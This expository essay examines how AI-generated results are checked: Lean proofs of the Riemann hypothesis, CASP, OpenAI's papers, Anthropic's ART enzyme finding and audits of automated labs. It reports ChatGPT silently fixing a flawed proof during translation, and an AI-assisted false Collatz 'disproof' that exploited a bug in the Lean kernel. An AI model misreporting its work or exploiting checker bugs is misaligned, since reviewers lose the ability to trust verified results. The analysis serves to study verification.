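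They presented the results in Rome at the end of November 2026. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, protein complexes and antibodies with their targets, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026). Their system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best of the resulting models. These rankings show that the team beat its rivals, but they don't measure how closely its models matched the experimental structures, and even the winner's models may be poor in a category where every team does badly.

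The round took place despite doubts about the contest's funding. A grant from the US National Institutes of Health had supported CASP from 2012 until the grant's project period ended in May 2025, and *Science* reported that summer that the contest was close to shutting down. The grant was worth $638,990 in 2023, according to NIH RePORTER's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. At that rate, a two-year round costs about $1.3 million, or roughly $13,000 for each of the 101 structures assessed in 2024, excluding the laboratories' cost of solving them.

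## AI proofs of 2026: the Riemann hypothesis and the OpenAI papers

CASP's organisers can score a predicted protein structure because a laboratory has already determined the real one. Nobody had an answer to compare with Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. On 20 November 2026 he released about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. He and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), it ran to more than 250,000 pages, or almost 14 years of reading at 50 pages a day, and he chose not to publish it.

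### Zeros and primes

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for numbers s larger than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

When s is 2, for example, the total is about 1.645. Leonhard Euler found that he could get the same total by multiplying one factor for each prime number, 1/(1 − 1/2ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/3ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/5ˢ) × …. This works because every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and asked where it equals zero. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly ½.

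The positions of the zeros determine how far the primes can deviate from their expected pattern. The standard estimate for the number of primes below a million is about 78,628, which is 130 more than the true number, 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes below x never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million. Mathematicians had assumed this in thousands of published results.

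Alpöge's proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem about equations. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, and a tenfold zero counts as ten of them. So if such a polynomial has a tenfold zero at every solution of an equation, the equation has at most ten solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a tenfold zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating one with a very long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The work took from 6 October to 16 November, and Alpöge says he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

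Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard published a post on his blog, Xena, with four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. The people who checked Alpöge's code worked through all four.

### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

Buzzard's example of a bad formal statement is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard's version replaces positive integers with natural numbers, which include zero in Lean. This makes it false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well formed, but no proof of it would compile.

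People find this kind of mistake when they try to prove the theorem. But a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove, such as typing 3 instead of 2 in the formal statement of the Kepler conjecture, goes unnoticed that way, so somebody has to read the statement to catch it.

For the Riemann hypothesis there is little to read. The formal statement covers every complex number s and has four parts:

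| Part of the statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | If s is a zero of the zeta function |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and is not −2, −4, −6 and so on |
| `s ≠ 1` | and is not 1, where the zeta function is infinite, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is ½. |

Zero is a natural number here too, which is why the second line has n + 1 instead of n. Writing −2n by mistake would also have excluded s = 0, but that would have done no harm because ζ(0) is −½, not 0.

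This statement was already part of Mathlib, and neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Because nobody could adjust the statement to suit the proof, the result had some of the protection that CASP gets from scoring every team by measures it developed in earlier rounds.

Other theorems take far more reading. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to thousands of pages. The formal statement refers to many specific groups, most of which Mathlib does not yet define, so it relies on an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of that library, and Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of them contain definitions that affect the theorem's meaning. When he wrote, he had not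 met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 that fit into no regular family.

Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof would compile. But a proof could still compile if a definition were so broad that it let in groups that do not belong, since a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove, so somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines.

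### Does the code compile?

When Lean compiles a proof, it processes every file and reports any step that fails. Large proofs need large computers. Anthropic reports that Claude had earlier written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, working largely on its own for 11 days. The company asked Buzzard to look at the proof, which was 13 million lines long. He put it in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because unknown code could in theory delete his files, and the computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

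Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled the Riemann proof on the day it came out and published a running log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC. By the next day, dozens of other people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, a file that lists every step in a form other programs can check.

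### Does the code prove that statement?

Lean code can compile without proving what it appears to prove. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, add the difficult part as a new axiom, or change a definition. If a file defined its own `riemannZeta` that always equalled 1, the function would have no zeros and the hypothesis would be trivially true, but the headline theorem would look exactly the same.

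Sutherland checked for these problems and found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out both `sorry` and added axioms. The 8,322 Mathlib files it relied on were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. Other volunteers had put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two programs, Comparator and con-leche, confirmed that this statement matched the theorem Alpöge's code proved, including the definitions behind it.

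### Is the checker sound?

Until the summer of 2026, Lean users had little reason to worry about the kernel. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof even though it was invalid.

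*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain falsehood. A bug that allows such a proof is the most serious kind, because any statement can be proved from a falsehood. He reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

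The disproof had also passed nanoda, a separate checker written in a different programming language. Nanoda had a bug unrelated to the kernel's, which its developers had fixed a week earlier, and Kumar's repository passed the version from before the fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its author had copied that part of the design.

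Independent checkers give good protection against accidents. If an accidental error slips past each of two checkers one time in 10,000, and their faults are unrelated, it slips past both one time in 100 million. Those odds don't apply to someone looking for a false proof that passes both, because they can keep trying until they find one. AI models have made that search much easier. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to, but he still considers the worry reason enough to act.

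The developers responded by looking for more bugs themselves. A researcher at OpenAI used a cybersecurity AI system to find further mistakes in the kernel, all of which nanoda would have caught. The developers also encouraged people to write more checkers, and a public test site now lists 36. Breitner wanted a checker that came with a proof that it could never accept a false theorem, and he started work on 30 July. He first planned a program that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran, but this made it too slow for practical use. He then created con-leche, which comes with a proof about the checker itself, so it does not have to justify its steps on every run.

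Con-leche was only just ready when Alpöge released his proof. By 22:05 UTC that evening Sutherland had these results:

| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes |
| con-leche, newest version | Accepted the exported proof in 3 minutes |
| lean4lean | Accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only after he raised a time limit |
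| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | No verdict, because they could not process one construction in the proof |

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had produced the proof. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated most of them, also with Claude Code. Claude only ran other people's programs, so the checks did not rely on its opinion of the proof. Sutherland also published the exported proof and the commands, so anyone who has a computer with about 100 gigabytes of memory can run the checks without Claude.

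The certificate that the Lean and Mathlib communities issued on the afternoon of 21 November listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. But Maier reported that the kernel was still checking it the next morning, and that part of the Comparator run Buzzard was waiting for was also unfinished. The discrepancy mattered little, because the kernel had already accepted every file separately.

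### Five theorems and one certificate

Alpöge's code proves five theorems, and the two communities certified one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The other four concern Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function. One example is 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, which mathematicians use to compare the primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave a remainder of 3. The corresponding claim about the zeros of Dirichlet L-functions is a generalised Riemann hypothesis.

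Sutherland's and Rubinstein's programs each checked all five theorems. Rubinstein's page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) links to an explanation of why the formal statements mean what they should. The generalised theorem has therefore passed the same mechanical tests as the original hypothesis, but the communities vouched that experts had read the formal statement only in the original's case. Mathematicians also use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for claims about much broader families of functions, which Alpöge's code does not cover.

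### Applying the questions to OpenAI's papers

Alpöge's proof got so much attention that volunteers answered Buzzard's questions almost at once. OpenAI's 722 papers, released in October, shared the available attention. Most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Alpöge, by contrast, had guided Claude through repeated rounds of work.

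Buzzard estimates that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. He counted 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main result. Paper 194, for example, proves a conjecture of Christer Lech's in algebra that had been open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself, but it is not Lech's conjecture. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a hurried reader could easily assume that code released alongside a paper verified its main result.

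OpenAI has retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Papers with code are probably safer, but these retractions are weak evidence of that. Since 55% of the papers have no code, all three retractions would fall among them about 17% of the time (0.55³) even if code made no difference. If the three papers shared one mistake, they count as a single event, with a probability of 55%. The better reason to trust the papers with code is that Lean's kernel checks signs, though this only helps if somebody has confirmed what the code proves.

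### A checked theorem and an unchecked argument

Even when the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. They asked ChatGPT to translate a proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

They deliberately made their proof wrong by factorising the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0, while the original expression is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which makes the claim obvious because neither the square nor x + 1 is negative. ChatGPT used the correct version without mentioning the change, and its Lean proof compiled. A user who saw only that result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

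They found similar differences in one of OpenAI's best-known results. On 8 September OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. It published a paper and Lean code. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's derivatives up to order m, using the derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem uses derivatives up to order m + 5, so it assumes more and is weaker. The Lean code also uses a different argument and a different bound for a term involving pressure.

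Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. They argue that the code does not verify the paper. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse a lemma, because they may need the version with four extra derivatives, which no kernel has checked. Bastounis and colleagues recommend that such papers go through ordinary peer review.

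They also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text. This does not rule out faithful translations of particular papers, and mathematicians have produced several.

Alpöge avoided the problem by publishing no written proof, but the problem will return as soon as people write one. Rubinstein has used three AI systems to draft a 265-page guide to the argument, which readers will have to check as they would any other mathematical text.

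### A human draft and a human committee

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, hurriedly posted a 940-page draft proof of a generalised Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo, a researcher at Stanford, had written it without using AI. The Chinese outlet 大皖新闻 reports in *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026) that Masullo had started 12 years earlier and that his version covered more functions than Claude's.

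Brian Conrad, also at Stanford, had been reading the draft for months. "It is so far looking good," Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement*, adding that he had great faith in Conrad's judgement. Masullo and Conrad knew of some gaps, and the plan had been to spend another year improving the text before announcing it. About eight hours after the announcement, Vakil added that several people had reported problems, found with the help of various AI models. According to IANS (2026), he said Masullo would have to resolve these before mathematicians could accept the proof.

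The AI models were not necessarily better judges than Conrad, who may have been concentrating on whether the main ideas worked. But a reported error is much easier to check than a whole proof. If someone reports a faulty step on page 300, the author can look at that page and decide for himself whether the objection is right. So an AI reviewer can be useful here even if nobody knows how reliable it is.

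OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory got a more traditional reception. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and OpenAI proved that its pure quantum form is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. A computer had checked the proof before OpenAI released it on 26 October, and a committee of five outside experts also accepted it in November.

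The Yang–Mills committee could leave the individual steps to a computer, whereas the twelve referees of the Kepler proof had spent years trying to certify calculations they could not check. The committee's members, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, also objected in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests, a kind of fault that Lean cannot detect.

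### Certainty without understanding

Many mathematicians think that this checking misses the purpose of a proof. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in September 2026. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

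Terence Tao, who signed the statement, had made the argument more concretely eight days earlier. Tao (2026) wrote that engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their fluid simulations work, so a theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations would not change much for them. The problem was valuable because mathematicians expected to learn a great deal by solving it. He feared that a largely AI-generated solution would spoil the problem as a source of further advances, and OpenAI announced its proof five days later.

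On 20 November, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, came first because people could read it. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, this time with no outside force acting on the fluid, came second. Its strategy was clear, but it still had to be written up properly as a paper. The Riemann proof came last. All three results have Lean proofs, so the ranking doesn't reflect how certain they are.

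Benjamin Friedman explains in Proofs and Prompts that a certificate doesn't show mathematicians why a claim is true. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. A straight line can cross a circle at most twice, and anyone who doubts this can try to picture a third crossing and see why it's impossible. Friedman thinks that mathematicians build their intuition through thousands of such attempts. Lean can check a proof step by step for them, but they don't gain the intuition that comes from making those attempts themselves.

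The medallists' objection is a good reason not to stop at the certificate, but it is not a reason to doubt the theorem, and they did not offer it as one. A certificate can also help people understand a proof, because they know before they start that the proof is correct. Conrad did not know this during the months he spent on Masullo's draft, but anyone who studies Alpöge's argument does.

Formal checking also lets people simplify a proof without worrying that they have broken it. On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Comparator confirmed that it proved the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it. The whole run took Rubinstein five hours. If Sernau's group had shortened a 250,000-page written proof that much, a referee would have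 had to start again from the beginning.

Shorter code does not explain the proof. Rubinstein's guide deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, but it proves none of them in full. The four-colour theorem is a discouraging precedent, because fifty years later nobody has found a proof that avoids a long list of cases. But that proof contained little more than the list, while Alpöge's draws on large parts of modern number theory, and mathematicians who know those parts have begun to study it. On 1 December hundreds of people crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

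Tao has been looking for ways to use AI that add to human understanding instead of replacing it. In October, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, he asked readers to use AI to explore different arguments for a recent result in number theory. He also noted that the Riemann proof at least has a human author, Alpöge, whom people can ask for help, even if Alpöge is still learning parts of it himself.

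Other mathematicians can now use the theorem. Results that had assumed the Riemann hypothesis no longer depend on an unproved claim. Volunteers have already combined Alpöge's code with an earlier formal proof to establish Robin's inequality, which bounds the sum of a number's divisors and is equivalent to the hypothesis.

The Lean and Mathlib communities took one day to declare "full confidence" in the proof, compared with 16 years for a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. But Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted on 25 November that the proof still lacked a definitive written account and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for this problem too.

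## AI findings in the laboratory: an enzyme system, new materials and a rediscovered mechanism

To check an AI system's finding about enzymes or crystals, biologists and chemists have to run experiments, because they have no equivalent of Lean's kernel. Each experiment checks only part of the claim.

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. The company wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had discovered the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system occurs in the DNA of phages and centres on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A partner gene and a long series of evenly spaced repeats lie beside the enzyme's gene. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.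 Anthropic calls the combination ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

### From 1.9 billion clusters to 19 reports

Biologists usually search large DNA databases with programs that look for features chosen in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in their preprint about ART, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that such programs miss any oddity nobody thought to specify. A person reading the sequences might notice it, but no one can read billions of them. Yoon and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could do the reading.

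*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Claude was asked to find new reverse transcriptase systems among 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. One agent planned and ran each task, another reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, with no human input. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read. Anthropic's announcement rounds the last two figures to 3,500 and 20.

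An agent found ART during a detour. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before writing this up, it counted the repeats and checked known systems and published papers for anything similar.

After that, people did more than the announcement suggests. Anthropic wrote that its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the preprint's description of a second phase, in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". ART still counts as an AI-originated finding because an agent picked it out.

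### Four claims about ART

Readers of the announcement could easily run together four claims, for which the evidence is very uneven.

| Claim | Evidence by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| The pattern exists | Strong: the repeats are in the DNA, and phages copy them into RNA |
| The pattern is new | Disputed: no known publication, but a Copenhagen group says it had already seen it |
| The enzyme is active | None yet |
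| The system does something useful | None yet |

Anyone who has the DNA sequence can check that the repeats are there. According to Constantin, each array has between 3 and 21 copies of a short repeat. If the repeat were 20 letters long, two given stretches of that length in a random sequence would match about once in 4²⁰ tries, or once in a trillion, because DNA has four letters. Chance can't plausibly explain a whole series of such matches at regular intervals. The check is the same whether a person or an AI agent noticed the repeats.

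In laboratory tests, Anthropic's scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs accounted for up to 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Because that share is so large, the array probably benefits the phage.

But the RNAs come from the array, so they don't show that the enzyme works. According to the preprint, the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does for the phage. The comparison with CRISPR is based on the layout of the DNA, and ART lacks the *cas* genes that sit beside CRISPR arrays. A somewhat better reason for interest is that, according to Anthropic, only a handful of known systems combine these features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. It is therefore reasonable to guess that ART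 can too, and to spend laboratory time finding out.

Many biologists thought it was an overstatement to call the finding a "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, cites a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who said such AI systems are "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". He noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing who read the preprint for Anthropic, was more positive, calling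 the work "genuinely intriguing".

The critics are right about where most of the work lies, but their complaint applies less to the preprint, whose abstract concludes only that language models can "initiate" discoveries. Even that claim is hard to judge from ART alone, because ART is one of 19 reports and presumably one of the best. Somebody would have to test the other 18 to find out how often the agents' reports are worth following up.

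### Who saw the repeats first?

Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement that biologists already knew of the reverse transcriptase in ART, so the claim of novelty depends on the repeats and the partner gene. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group found them first. Bot Mutiny, relaying the *New York Times*, reports that he came across the enzymes in 2022 in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, and that his group nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The group had published nothing about them, but it had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it.

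Mestre told CNN that the two findings were "essentially the same", according to Recul. He does not accuse Anthropic of taking his work deliberately, and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its molecular biologists have no access to them.

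Reports differ on when Mestre knew of the system. Martínez Ron (2026), in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*, reports Mestre's claim that he described it in 2022. But in the *Times*, Mestre said his group had been aware of the repeats for "more than one year", which could mean that he knew the enzymes before he noticed what lay beside them. Only the repeats and the partner gene bear on whether ART was new. Dated drafts of his dissertation, some of which are in his private Claude account, could settle when he noticed them.

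Those drafts could show that Mestre was first, but not whether Claude had learned from him. Anthropic's best evidence that it hadn't is the record of the search. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats in the DNA itself, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Those signals are more informative than the model's own explanation, which may not match how it reached a result, and they make it likely that Claude did see the pattern. They don't explain why an agent looked beside that particular enzyme, and something learned in training could have influenced that choice without appearing in the transcript. An outside examiner with access to the training data could check it for Mestre's findings. Without that check, the public has only Anthropic's denial and Mestre's suspicion, which he says he can't prove.

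A literature search can turn up earlier reports of a finding, but the absence of such reports doesn't fully establish that the finding is new. Specialists know many things they have not published, and neither an AI agent nor a referee can look those up. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the *Times* that "many of us know about these systems". The safest wording is Anthropic's own in its reply, that the company knows of no earlier publication.

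The dispute affects who gets credit but has little bearing on whether ART exists. If the two groups worked independently, Mestre's observation even counts as a replication.

### Forty-one materials in 17 days

In materials science, misidentifying what is in a sample can also make a known substance look new. In November 2023 a group led by Gerbrand Ceder at Berkeley reported in *Nature* on the A-Lab, an automated laboratory for making inorganic powders. The group chose 58 compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Software trained on published papers proposed recipes, robots mixed the ingredients and heated them in furnaces, and another program identified the products from their X-ray patterns. If a recipe failed, the system could try another. The group reported that the A-Lab made 41 of the 58 compounds in 17 days, and described those 41 as novel.

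The following year Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues went through the published X-ray patterns by hand. They concluded in *PRX Energy* that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. In some cases the program had fitted the pattern so badly that a chemist would have rejected the identification. But the most common problem was disorder, and they judged that about two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known materials whose atoms are arranged less neatly than the calculations assumed.

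One of the targets, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how this can happen. It has three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, with each metal in its own fixed positions. But there is already a known material with the same ratio, in which the two metals are scattered at random over those positions. Chemists can make it because magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same crystal structure and mix in any proportion.

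A chemist can tell the two apart with X-rays, because the X-ray pattern depends on how often the crystal's structure repeats. The colours on a chessboard repeat every two squares. If someone shuffled them at random, only the grid would still be regular, and it repeats every square. Similarly, an ordered crystal repeats over a longer distance than a shuffled one, which adds extra peaks to its X-ray pattern. If those peaks are missing, the chemist has no evidence of the ordered compound, even if all the other peaks are where she expected them.

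The A-Lab's check on its products was not independent of the calculations that chose its targets. Those calculations assumed ordered atoms, and the program that looked for the targets in the X-ray patterns compared the patterns with the same ordered structures, so neither step could show that a product was disordered. Leeman and colleagues could find this problem because they did not share the assumption and because the A-Lab team had published its patterns.

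Ceder conceded that a person could have analysed the X-ray data better, but maintained that the laboratory had made the compounds it reported. He said the purpose had been to show what an automated laboratory could do. Robots that can prepare dozens of difficult compositions in 17 days are useful even if none of the products is new. But the paper had called the materials novel, so it had to show that they were, and X-ray patterns that fit a known material equally well don't show that.

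Researchers soon doubted the predictions as well as the A-Lab. Later in 2024, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at Santa Barbara, examined crystals from GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that had predicted hundreds of thousands of stable ones. They found very few that were at once new, believable and useful. Many looked like ordered versions of familiar materials or slight variations on them.

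### An answer nobody had published

Nobody could compare the findings reported from ART and the A-Lab with a known answer. In early 2025 a group at Imperial College London made that comparison for Google's AI co-scientist, a set of agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them.

José Penadés and his colleagues study pieces of DNA that sit in bacterial chromosomes and spread from cell to cell. Some of these elements make their own protein shells, but they have to take the tails that get the shells into new cells from phages. A tail usually fits only certain bacteria, yet the group had found the same elements in quite different species and had spent years working out why. Its experiments showed that the elements can take tails from different phages and so get into the bacteria that each phage infects.

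Before publishing this, the group asked the co-scientist how the elements could occur in so many species. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, and the one it ranked highest was the group's own answer. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

Like CASP, this was a strong test because the answer was unpublished and the group had settled it by experiment before asking. The hypothesis was also specific. A vague one, such as that the elements had adapted to several hosts, would have fitted almost any result.

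The objection is that published work had already nearly revealed the answer. In 2023 the group published a paper whose title already said that these elements steal phage tails to spread, and *New Scientist* reported that the co-scientist had been able to use it. The system still had to suggest that the tails could come from phages of different species. Penadés himself said that the pieces had all been published separately and that the system had put them together. Scientists also build on published hints, so the result still has some value, but it is much less impressive than the feat some newspapers described, in which years of laboratory work were compressed into two days.

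The people who wrote the question knew the answer. They may have unintentionally helped by including the relevant facts and leaving out the rest, much as the person holding the card may have given Richet's guessers faint cues. To prevent this, a scientist who doesn't know the answer could write the question.

The test also consisted of a single question. A system that solves only one such problem in five would have a 20% chance of passing. CASP's 2024 round, by comparison, had 101 structures. A better test would collect unpublished results from many laboratories, put the questions to AI systems and to specialists who haven't heard the answers, and report every result. If the specialists did as well as the AI systems after reading the same papers, the hints would explain most of the success.

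Penadés said that the other four hypotheses also made sense, and that his group had begun to investigate one it had never considered. So an expert could not have identified the right hypothesis by plausibility alone. Penadés knew which one was right because his group had done the experiments.

Mestre's unpublished work might have served as the same kind of test for Claude, but he had typed it into Claude, so the match raised suspicion instead. Laboratories that want to test AI systems on unpublished results will have to keep those results away from the companies' models, much as CASP's contributors keep their structures out of papers and talks.

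### Checking a report sentence by sentence

Even without a known answer to compare it with, a reader can check a sample of the statements in a long AI-written report. Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of the research organisation FutureHouse, had outside scientists do this for Kosmos, an AI system it released in November 2025. Kosmos takes a dataset and a goal, works for up to 12 hours, and writes a report that cites the code or paper behind each statement. The scientists rated 102 statements from three reports.

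| Type of statement | Rated | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

People usually quote the overall figure of 79.4%, but a discovery is normally an interpretation, and only 57.9% of the interpretations were right. The sample had only 19 of them, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. A conclusion may also depend on several statements. If it needed one statement of each of the three types, and their errors were independent, all three would be right 0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579 = 41% of the time.

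The raters could check most statements about data analyses or published papers fairly mechanically, by rerunning the analysis or looking up the paper. To rate an interpretation, they had to judge whether the evidence supported it. Experts may disagree about that, so some of the "accurate" and "inaccurate" ratings given to interpretations may turn out to be wrong.

A later audit, *When AI Does Science* (2025), applied a stricter test to fewer claims. It checked whether randomly chosen genes would do as well as the ones in three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation biology. The first hypothesis was that the activity of a gene called CDO1 predicts how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. The correlation was 0.70, and only about 4 in 1,000 random genes matched it. The second, about DNA repair genes, did no better than random sets of genes. The third, a group of 12 genes meant to predict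 whether prostate cancer returns, had some predictive power, but other groups of genes had about as much. Like LIGO's time shifts, the random genes show how often an equally strong result would turn up by chance. The test takes little work, and anyone with the data can run it on similar claims, whether they come from an AI or a person.

Both audits used only computational analysis, so they could show that CDO1 is associated with the response to radiation in one dataset, but not that it causes the response.

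### What an experiment costs

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is fairly quick, such as mathematics. The post describes an experiment in which Claude designed small proteins meant to stick to particular targets, which is how many drugs work. The designs took Claude one or two days. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then had to make and test the proteins, which takes weeks.

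Of the 1,320 designs tested, 354 bound their targets. The published rate of 27% includes the failures, so it is a much better guide to Claude's reliability than one striking success like ART. The results still needed interpretation. Anthropic left out one of the 16 targets because the protein clumped together and stuck to things indiscriminately, so nobody could tell real binding from false. Against another target, none of the 90 designs passed, but one gave a weak signal that reappeared when the test was repeated, and somebody had to decide that this did not count. The tests were also partial, since a protein that binds its target in a dish may still be useless as a drug, which is why rentosertib had to go through a clinical trial.

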